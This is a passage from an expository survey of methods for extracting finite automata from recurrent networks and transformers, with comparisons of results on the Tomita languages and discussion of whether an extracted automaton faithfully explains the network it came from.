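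With 300 strings, this method recovered the correct automaton for the first six Tomita languages every time. For the seventh, it did so in three of five runs and averaged 99.6% accuracy. Merrill and Tsilivis also tried k-means with 20 clusters, which is close to LISOR-k with a minimisation step added. It found the correct automaton for the first six languages, including the three-zeros rule, but its accuracy on the seventh was only 57%.

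Clustering alone therefore doesn't explain LISOR's poor results on the three-zeros task. Merrill and Tsilivis trained their networks on 100,000 strings instead of 3,000, and gave them the right answer after every symbol instead of only at the end. Their networks had no gates, but they had 100 units in a single layer and learned each rule perfectly.

The length of training also affects the extracted automata. The networks were perfectly accurate after one or two passes through the training data, but Merrill and Tsilivis continued to 22 passes and extracted automata along the way. For most of the languages, later automata tended to have fewer states before minimisation. For the sixth language, extracting the correct automaton took far fewer strings after 20 passes than after two. Extra training seems to push equivalent hidden states together. The size of an automaton can therefore depend on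 when training stopped, even if the network's answers on the test strings stay the same.

### Networks that behave like automata from the start

Some researchers avoid the difficulty of extraction by changing the network. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, give the network a fixed number of vectors called centroids, which it learns along with its weights. At each step, the network calculates a provisional hidden state $u$ and compares it with every centroid $s_i$. The new hidden state is a mixture of the centroids:

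$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{(u \cdot s_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(u \cdot s_j)/\tau}}, \qquad h = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how even the mixture is. Suppose the products $u \cdot s_i$ for three centroids are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the centroids get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.1, the first gets more than 0.999. In the limit of zero temperature, the hidden state is always one of the centroids, so a GRU of this kind becomes a finite automaton.

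Wang and colleagues tested the method on the five Tomita languages that an ordinary GRU could learn within an hour, and recovered the minimal automaton for all five. The network had 50 centroids available but used only as many as it needed. On film reviews, an LSTM with ten centroids had an error rate of 9.2%, compared with 10.1% for an ordinary LSTM. The centroids restrict only the hidden state and leave the cell state free, so 9.2% isn't the error rate of a ten-state automaton. On a task with nested parentheses, the network used two main hidden states, one for accepting and one for rejecting. It counted the depth of nesting in its cell state, so a reader who saw only the two hidden states would miss most of the computation.

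In *DeepDFA*, Umili and Capobianco (2024) train a model whose parameters are an automaton's transition table. Each entry starts as a set of probabilities for the next state. A temperature parameter falls during training until one probability in each set is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. They then read off the automaton and minimise it. At a low enough temperature, the model and the automaton are the same, so fidelity isn't a concern.

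DeepDFA found an automaton of the right size for all seven Tomita languages. Umili and Capobianco also trained ordinary GRUs and LSTMs and applied Weiss and colleagues' extraction method to the best of them. Extraction did equally well on every language except the sixth, where its automata averaged 170.6 states although three are enough. For random automata with 30 states and three symbols, DeepDFA averaged 28 states and 100% accuracy, while extraction averaged 373 states and 62%. These averages cover only the best five of ten runs, and accuracy here means agreement with the original rule, not with the network.

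Even when the target automata had ten states and three symbols, the extracted automata averaged 296 states, whereas Weiss and colleagues had usually got 10 or 11. They had kept only networks that scored at least 99.9% on a separate set of strings, which may explain much of the difference.

The results for the three-zeros rule are below. The state counts for state merging and LISOR include the states that their papers leave out.

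| Method | Kind of network | States | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISOR-k (Hou and Zhou) | MGU | 14.6 on average | 70% |
| LISOR-k (Hou and Zhou) | GRU | over 160 on average | 70%, in two runs of five |
| Queries (Weiss and colleagues) | GRU | 4 | 100% |
| State merging (Merrill and Tsilivis) | simple recurrent network | 4 | 100% |
| Centroids (Wang and colleagues) | modified GRU | 4 | 100% |
| Trained transition table (Umili and Capobianco) | none | 4 | 100% |

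Methods that build the automaton's structure into a model are attractive for someone who is free to choose which model to use, but they can't help someone who wants to understand an ordinary network they already have.

The kind of automaton also matters. In *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained networks to add two numbers digit by digit, with random noise that pushed the hidden units towards 1 or −1. In base ten, a standard network learned the task perfectly, but its automaton was too complicated to show. When they added a separate layer to combine the current input with the memory, only two recurrent units stayed active.

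The difference comes from what the state has to record during addition. A person only has to remember whether to carry a one from one column to the next. In the standard network, the output depends only on the hidden state, so the state has to record both the carry and the digit to be written, which takes 20 states. If the output can also depend on the current input, as in the Mealy machine that Smeenk and colleagues learned, two states are enough to do the same sums.

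### Large vocabularies

The Tomita languages have two symbols, whereas text has thousands of words. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show the effect of a larger vocabulary in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They extracted automata from two LSTMs, one that sorted news headlines into seven topics and one that recognised abusive comments. Like Hou and Zhou, they used k-means, but they clustered the network's outputs after each word instead of its hidden states, and they kept all the observed transitions as probabilities.

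The headlines contain 20,317 different words, and Wei and colleagues estimate that half of them occur no more than about twice. With 40 states, most entries in the table therefore have no data. Treating the missing entries as zeros gave a fidelity of 26% on headlines and 57% on comments. Spreading the probability evenly over all states raised this to 60% and 86%, and using the transitions of similar states raised it to 80% and 91%. Further adjustments and extra sentences made by swapping in synonyms brought the final figures to 84% and 94%.

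Adding states sometimes reduced fidelity. With the two simpler methods of filling in missing entries, fidelity fell steadily as the number of clusters rose from 10 to 50, because the same data had to cover more entries. This may also be why Hou and Zhou got their best results on film reviews with only two clusters.

A fidelity of 84% on seven topics is good, but a person could not run this automaton by hand. Each word has its own 40-by-40 table of probabilities, for a total of about 32 million numbers. Reading one word takes 1,600 multiplications, almost as many as the 1,620 per symbol for Hou and Zhou's GRU. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the transitions are hard to grasp directly, and they use the tables to study how individual words affect the network. An extracted automaton can therefore lose the advantage in simulatability that made automata attractive.

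In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extract lattice automata, which can handle very large or infinite alphabets. Infinite alphabets matter in practice because recurrent networks usually read vectors of numbers. Hou and Zhou's film-review networks, for example, read each word as a list of 300 numbers. Slimi and colleagues begin their evaluation with the Tomita languages.

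### Recent methods and transformers

Two other recent papers improve on steps that LISOR handles crudely. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) also clusters hidden states and keeps the most common transition, but it splits a state when the same symbol leads from it to different states. In the earlier example, cluster 5 would become two states, one leading to cluster 2 and the other to cluster 7. This would preserve the forty rarer transitions but make the automaton larger.

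*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) extracts an automaton without clustering. It starts with a separate state for every input sequence and merges two states when the network's hidden vectors for them are identical. Merging them loses nothing, because the network will respond identically to any input that follows. However, the automaton will be finite and small only if training has brought many hidden vectors together, as seems to have happened in Merrill and Tsilivis's longer runs.

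Most current language models are transformers, which process all the symbols of an input together and have no hidden state that they update one symbol at a time. To extract automata from them, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, first train a recurrent network to imitate a transformer's answers and its internal summary of each string, then apply Weiss and colleagues' method to the recurrent network. The resulting automaton approximates the recurrent network, which is itself an approximation of the transformer.

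Zhang and colleagues tested automaton extraction on BERT, a transformer that classifies text, using 16 simple rules. For the three-zeros rule, BERT and the extracted automaton both classified every test string correctly, so they agreed completely. BERT failed to learn five of the rules, scoring about 50% on each, and for four of these the automaton's agreement with BERT was between 69% and 76%. One of the five was to accept binary numbers divisible by three. Three states are enough for this rule, but the automaton extracted from BERT had far more. Zhang and colleagues report around 30 states for rules that BERT had difficulty learning, and they take this as a sign that it had memorised particular strings instead of learning the rule.

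The fifth failure was parity, which depends on whether a given symbol appears an odd or even number of times. The automaton agreed with BERT on 99.6% of strings, but the recurrent network it was extracted from agreed with BERT on only 50%. It is hard to see how an automaton built from such a poor imitation could match BERT so closely, unless BERT gave nearly the same answer to every string and the automaton happened to give that answer too.

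An automaton may not be the best form for describing a transformer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts short programs in a language designed to express the operations that transformers perform. It finds that transformers trained on a single artificial task often carry out a simple program in this language, provided they also succeed on strings longer than those in training. It is still unknown whether this is true of language models, which learn many tasks at once.

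## Whether an extracted automaton explains the network it came from

An automaton can produce the same outputs as a network without working the way the network does. Suppose two networks accept exactly the strings with an odd number of 1s. One has a unit that flips between two values at every 1. The other counts the 1s, and its classifier checks at the end whether the count is odd. A perfect extraction method will return the same two-state automaton for both. That automaton describes the first network well, but a reader who took it as a full description of the second would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store the count.

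The automaton is still partly true of the second network. If a network and a minimal automaton agree on every possible string, each hidden state that the network can reach corresponds to exactly one state of the automaton. This holds because two strings that leave the network in the same hidden state get the same answers whatever input follows, and a minimal automaton has only one state for such strings. In the counting network, the odd counts correspond to one state and the even counts to the other. Perfect agreement therefore shows which differences between strings the network must keep track of, but not how it stores them or what else it stores.

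This argument fails if the agreement is imperfect, because the network may then have the same hidden state for two strings that the automaton separates. Hou and Zhou's film-review automata disagreed with their networks on more than a fifth of the reviews. For automata like these, we have to look inside the network to find out whether anything in it corresponds to the automaton's states.

### Kolen's two objections

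Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1993) argued that extraction methods can find automata that aren't there. Methods such as LISOR treat a cluster of nearby hidden states as one state. In automata theory, however, two states are the same only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs, and nearby hidden states can produce different outputs for the same future inputs.

In one of Kolen's examples, a system doubles a number between 0 and 1 at every step and keeps only the fractional part. An observer writes A if the number is below one third, B if it is in the middle third and C if it is above two thirds. The first eight letters are ABABCBAB whether the system starts from 0.300 or 0.301. The ninth is C for 0.300 and A for 0.301, because the gap between the two numbers has doubled at every step and is now large enough to change the letter.

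A recurrent network can behave in the same way. Kolen described one with three units and no input, which outputs A when its first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step the points were still close together, but the ball had stretched in one direction. At the seventh step, the network output A for some points and B for others. After 17 steps the points had begun to spread along a sheet, and after 50 they covered the network's whole *attractor*, the set of hidden states it settles into.

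If an extraction program treated those thousand points as one state, that state would lead sometimes to A and sometimes to B on the same input. The extracted machine would look nondeterministic even though the network is deterministic. Smaller clusters would only delay the problem by a few steps. Kolen adds that it is very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell a nondeterministic system with few states from a deterministic one with many.

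His network had no task to learn, so its behaviour is possible for a recurrent network but may not be typical of trained ones. Having to give the right answer on long strings discourages this behaviour somewhat, because a tiny difference early in the string could otherwise change the network's answer.

Kolen's other objection is that the kind of machine we find can depend on how we divide up the space. Suppose an observer checks a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals, writing r if it is on the right and l if it is on the left. If the wheel turns 50 degrees between checks, the record might begin rrrrllllrrrllll. At any fixed speed, the runs of r's and l's differ in length by at most one. Together, the runs from wheels of every speed form a language in which the numbers of r's and l's must be nearly equal, however large they are. No finite automaton can check that, so the language needs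 a more powerful description, a context-free grammar. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheels produce a language that needs a context-sensitive grammar, which is more powerful still.

I think this example is a weaker objection to extraction than the first. The observer of the wheel can draw the boundaries anywhere, but a network that accepts or rejects strings has a classifier that fixes the boundary between accepting and rejecting states. Beyond that, we need to separate two hidden states only if some continuation would be accepted from one and rejected from the other. Researchers' choices, such as the number of clusters, still affect the result, and Omlin and Giles (1996) acknowledge that their clustering algorithm can extract different automata.

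### Clusters in networks that have learned nothing

Hidden states can form well-separated clusters in an untrained network, so a plot of such clusters may not be good evidence that a network has learned an automaton's states. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, gave two-unit networks random weights and ran them on strings of up to eight letters from the artificial grammar that Reber had used with people. The hidden states clustered by the last two letters read. In this grammar, those two letters determine the automaton's state, so the clusters matched the automaton's states even though the networks had never learned the grammar.

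Hidden states can form clusters even before training because each input symbol tends to squeeze the whole space of hidden states into a smaller region. The latest symbol determines the region, the symbol before it determines a smaller region inside that one, and so on. Cleeremans and colleagues had attributed similar clusters to training, although the clusters already appeared in a diagram made before training.

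The clusters that Hou and Zhou saw in their gated networks are therefore weak evidence about what those networks learned, unless untrained networks of the same kind lack them. The three-zeros task allows a stricter test, because recent symbols are enough to tell states A, B and C of its automaton apart, but not to identify the trap state, D. For example, the automaton is in D after 0001111 and in A after 1011111, although both strings end in the same four symbols. A network that only sorts strings by their latest symbols would eventually confuse the two states, so a cluster that corresponds to D whatever symbols follow the three zeros would be much better evidence of learning.

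### When a network must have an automaton's states

Some researchers responded to the first objection by building networks that can't drift. Zeng and colleagues replaced the continuous hidden state with a step function, so each unit can take only a few values. Das and Mozer made the network cluster its own states during training. Wang and colleagues' centroids are a later version of the same idea. Kolen saw little value in the step function because good algorithms for learning automata directly already existed, but the first objection no longer applies to networks of this kind.

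Casey (1996) gives a more general reply in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proving that a recurrent network that robustly performs a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mimic the minimal automaton for that computation. "Robustly" means that slight disturbances to the hidden state don't spoil the computation. Such a network must have a separate region of hidden states for each state of the automaton, and each region must have some thickness. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a section of an online text on recurrent networks and automata, gives the details.

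The text also defines what it means for a network to behave as a finite-state machine. If $X_q$ is the region for state $q$, and $f_s(X_q)$ is the set of hidden states that the network can move to from that region on reading the symbol $s$, then

$$f_s(X_q) \subseteq X_{\delta(q,s)}$$

for every state and symbol. In a network that implements the three-zeros automaton, a 0 must take every point in region B to some point in region C, and a 1 must take it to region A. The initial hidden state must lie in region A, and the classifier must accept every point in regions A, B and C and reject every point in region D.

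Kolen's drifting points are not a problem for a network that meets these conditions. Two points in region B may move apart, but they will always land in the same region as each other, so the network will always give them the same answers.

Casey's theorem doesn't tell us whether a particular trained network meets its conditions. *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995) gives a test for this. The test starts with the classifier's division of the reachable hidden states into two regions, accepted and rejected. If a symbol sends states in the same region to different regions, that region is split accordingly, and this repeats until no more splits are needed. If the process ends, the resulting automaton matches the network exactly.

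The process takes three steps on a network that has learned the three-zeros rule. First, the classifier separates D from the other states. The second step separates C from A and B, because a 0 takes the points in C to D. The third separates B from A, because a 0 takes the points in B to C.

A computer can't check infinitely many hidden states, so Blair and Pollack used a grid of points and compared a coarse grid with a finer one. If the extracted automaton keeps growing as the grid gets finer, the network probably doesn't match any finite automaton, except the enormous kind that can match any network run on a real computer. They applied the test to networks with two hidden units and 17 parameters, trained on small sets of examples from the seven Tomita languages.

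| Language | States on the coarse grid | States on the fine grid | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | not needed |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | still not finite-state |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | still not finite-state |
| 4 (three zeros) | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | not needed |
| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | still not finite-state |

All seven networks had learned their training examples by this point, but only the first and fifth seemed to be finite-state. Two more seemed to become finite-state with further training, while the other three were still not finite-state after 10,000 passes through the examples. The training sets were small, which probably made it easier for a network to fit them without becoming finite-state. Blair and Pollack stress that comparing two grids provides strong evidence but not proof.

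After 371 passes, the three-zeros network classified every training example correctly, but the test produced automata with up to 2,564 states. One pass later, after the weights had moved a total distance of only 0.004, the test stopped after three steps with the correct four-state automaton. That automaton describes only the later version of the network, but agreement on the training examples can't show this because it agrees with both versions on all of them.

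By contrast, the fifth network's hidden states looked scattered, with no obvious clusters, yet the test found a seven-state automaton. So visible clusters can appear in a network that has learned nothing and be absent from one that implements an automaton.

Kolen concedes that the network's actual dynamics may not matter if an engineer uses the network only to obtain an automaton and then discards it. Replacing the network in this way, as Hou and Zhou suggest, avoids the question of whether the automaton explains the network, but then the network's accuracy no longer counts in the automaton's favour.

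### Finding automaton states by decoding

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, looked for automaton states in about 500 recurrent networks. For each network, they generated a random regular expression, computed its minimal automaton (at most 14 states), and trained the network on 1,000 strings, half of which matched the expression. They then trained a decoder, a separate program that predicts the automaton's state from the network's hidden state after each symbol.

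The decoders weren't very accurate, and they got worse as the automata grew. Complicated decoders did no better than linear ones, which only take weighted sums of the hidden state's components. Michalenko and colleagues then merged the automaton's states two at a time, each time choosing the pair that most improved the decoder, and accuracy was high after a few merges. Merging always makes the task easier, since a decoder with only one possible answer is always right, but these merges raised accuracy more than random ones did.

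Many of the merged states made sense to a reader. For a language of simple email addresses, the first merges joined states in which the automaton reads a run of the letters a to d in different parts of the address. For a language of dates, they joined states that represent the same position in the string.

Michalenko and colleagues conclude that the networks learn a simplified version of the automaton. But merging any two states of a minimal automaton makes it misclassify some strings. So either the email network really has only one internal state for two parts of the address and gets some strings wrong, or it still separates the two states in a way that the decoders missed. Either could be true, since Michalenko and colleagues required the networks only to reach a certain level of accuracy, not to be perfect.

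Decoding also can't show that a network uses the information the decoder finds. One component of a hidden state might record whether the last symbol was a 1 but have no effect on the answer. The decoder would read that component as easily as one that affects the answer.

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* gives a different kind of evidence by following a recurrent network during training, as it learns to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. The training strings had at most ten symbols. At first, the network developed a separate hidden state for every string, which amounts to memorising them. As its training error reached zero, many of these states merged until only a finite number remained. From then on, the network was correct at every length tested, and a network trained on this task was still correct on strings of 10,000 symbols.

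The paper attributes the merging to training. Suppose two strings have nearby hidden states and require the same answer after any continuation, and the network already handles one of them correctly. Moving the other string's hidden state closer to the first will usually improve the network's answers for it. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged belonged to strings that require the same answer after any continuation. In Kolen's example, by contrast, nearby states move apart.

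Merrill and Tsilivis suggest another reason why a trained network might come to resemble an automaton. As training continues, the weights tend to grow, which pushes the output of tanh towards 1 or −1. A network whose units could only be 1 or −1 would have finitely many hidden states, so it would be an automaton. They offer this only as a possible explanation of their results.

But the merging in the odd-or-even network was incomplete. The automaton still had far more than two states when training ended, partly because the hidden states for short strings tended not to merge. A standard minimisation algorithm reduced it to two. The two-state version is easier to read and gives the same answers, but the larger one is closer to what the network does. Comparing two networks by their minimal automata could therefore miss real differences between them.

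It isn't clear that this account extends to transformers. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* found no clear merging of hidden states in a small transformer trained on a subtraction task, but it found a similar pattern in the attention matrix, which determines how much each position in the input draws on the others.

### Automata from game-playing networks

Another way to test an automaton's states is to force the network to use them. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, did this with gated networks that played six Atari video games. They trained a small network to compress the hidden state into a code of −1s, 0s and 1s and to reconstruct the hidden state from that code. They trained another to do the same for the original network's summary of the screen. Then they inserted both small networks into the original, so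 that its hidden state and screen summary had to pass through the codes.

If the network plays as well as before, whatever the codes leave out can't be essential to its play; otherwise, they have lost something it was using. Koul and colleagues then trained the altered network to imitate the original's choices more closely, extracted an automaton with an action attached to each state, and minimised it. They tried four code sizes for each game, so the results below are given as ranges.

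| Game | Original score | Score with codes inserted | Score after more training | States after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 |

The results for Freeway and Bowling are good evidence about the original networks, which played just as well after codes replaced their continuous memory. In Breakout, the same change removed most of the network's ability to play, and further training restored only about half of its score. One cause was that the altered network didn't press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The Breakout automaton describes this altered network, not the original, which clearly did something else after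 clearing the board.

Koul and colleagues used the automata to work out what role memory played in the networks. In Pong, each kind of screen always led to the same state, whatever the previous state was, so they concluded that the network reacts to the current screen and needs no memory. In Bowling, the automaton performed a fixed sequence of actions regardless of the screen, which isn't obvious from watching the game.

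Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, came to doubt that minimal automata were a good source of such explanations. Minimisation merges states that lead to the same actions, even if they arise in very different situations. In Pong, the screens that led into a single state of the minimal automaton appeared to have little in common. The researchers went back to the unminimised automata, which had hundreds or thousands of states, and simplified only the diagrams, for example by replacing each long sequence without branches with a single arrow. This left the points where the next state depended on the screen.

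The Pong automaton that Danesh and colleagues extracted from a newly trained network had just one choice that depended on the screen. It came up once per round and led into one of three loops. The screens that led to different loops were almost identical, except that the ball started in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds. When Danesh and colleagues removed all but one of the loops, the automaton still won every point. In automata for six other Atari games, they could also remove every choice that depended on the screen without lowering the score.

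One analysis suggests that a Pong network needs only the screen and no memory, while the other suggests that a Pong automaton can win without using the screen. These findings are compatible because the games were deterministic. If the same actions always produce the same screens, each screen can show how far the game has progressed, and a rule that responds to each screen will produce the same moves as a fixed list. But the two descriptions would lead a reader to expect different behavior if the ball moved in a new way. The researcher's choice of simplification therefore affected the explanation, which is a practical version of Kolen's second objection.

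Danesh and colleagues note that the unpruned automata did respond to the screen, although the pruning showed that they didn't need to. They compare the automaton to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes according to whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The temperature affects the driver's choice, but the driver could ignore it and do just as well. The experiment changed the automaton and not the original network, so it gives only indirect evidence about the network.

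The method gave more intuitive results on tasks with random starting positions. In one, the player moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The pruned automaton for this task had two points where the next state depended on the observation. It moved the cart left until the pole's velocity passed a threshold, then right. For a harder task, landing a spacecraft, pruning left about 200 such points, and Danesh and colleagues couldn't describe the automaton concisely.

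### Swapping states, and mappings that fit too much

Researchers who study the mechanisms of neural networks often intervene more directly by copying part of the network's internal state from one run to another. Suppose a network has read 11, which puts the three-zeros automaton in state A, and the next symbol is 0. The automaton moves to B and accepts. In a separate run, the network has read 100, which puts the automaton in state C. If we copy the part of the hidden state that supposedly represents the automaton's state from the second run into the first, the network should reject after reading the 0. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

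Copying the entire hidden state of a simple recurrent network or a GRU from one run into another would prove little. The run that received the state would continue exactly as the other would have, so the test would only compare outputs again. The test becomes informative when we copy only part of the hidden state, which requires a mapping that identifies the part representing the automaton's state.

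*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) shows that the result depends heavily on how complicated this mapping is allowed to be. It proves that, under certain assumptions, if the mapping can be any reversible function, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The main assumption is that the network's hidden state is different for every input, so the network never loses information.

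An arbitrarily flexible decoder can recover an automaton's state from a network that only stores its input. Suppose a network stores every symbol it has read as a digit of one long number. From that number, such a decoder can compute the state of the three-zeros automaton, the odd-or-even automaton, or any other automaton reading the same string. This doesn't show that the network implements them all, because the decoder computes the states.

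Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. They proposed an algorithm that checks the order of the names, then tried to match it to transformer language models of several sizes. With a flexible mapping, the accuracy of the swaps reached 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear mapping, the accuracy came close to 100% only in a fully trained model, and it rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance.

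Requiring a linear mapping makes the test much harder to pass by accident. But it assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some of it is stored differently. They know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow. Allowing too little complexity may miss a real match, while allowing too much will produce matches everywhere.

Their theorem still leaves some comparisons between networks and automata worthwhile. It proves that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples, and one of the algorithms they tested stayed at about 50% even with the flexible mapping. They also studied feed-forward networks and transformers, not recurrent networks. The theorem assumes that hidden states never coincide, but in the network that learned to tell odd from even, many strings ended up with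 the same hidden state. We can see this by comparing the vectors directly, without a flexible mapping.

Michalenko and colleagues' results are also more convincing because linear decoders did as well as complicated ones. Still, random networks can produce both clusters and successful swaps, so any method for finding an automaton's states should also be tried on an untrained network. The same check makes sense for methods that describe a network with something other than an automaton, such as the RASP decompiler, which extracts short programs from transformers.

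### What a reader of the automaton can say about the network

Suppose one of Hou and Zhou's film-review automata rejects a review, and the last word to change its state was "boring". A reader can conclude that "boring" led the automaton to its verdict, and that the network probably gave the same verdict. But even if the network did reject the review, the reader can't conclude that it did so because of "boring", since it might have responded to the opening sentence instead. The reader can test this by deleting the word and running the network again, but then the evidence comes from the network, and the automaton has only helped the reader choose which word to test.

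If the automaton matches the network on every string, both respond in the same way to every change in the input. So, in the sense of causation that Miller treats as basic, any input symbols that the automaton shows to be a cause of its answer are also a cause of the network's answer. The reader can correctly explain that the network rejected 10001 because of the three zeros, without knowing anything about its weights. This explanation would be just as good whether the network worked by counting, by memorising or by some method that nobody has thought of.

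Even then, the reader can't predict from the automaton alone what will happen if someone changes the network. Two networks with the same automaton may respond differently to noise in their hidden states, to rounding their weights or to further training. To predict these responses, an engineer needs to know how the network represents the automaton's states, which requires tests on the hidden states.
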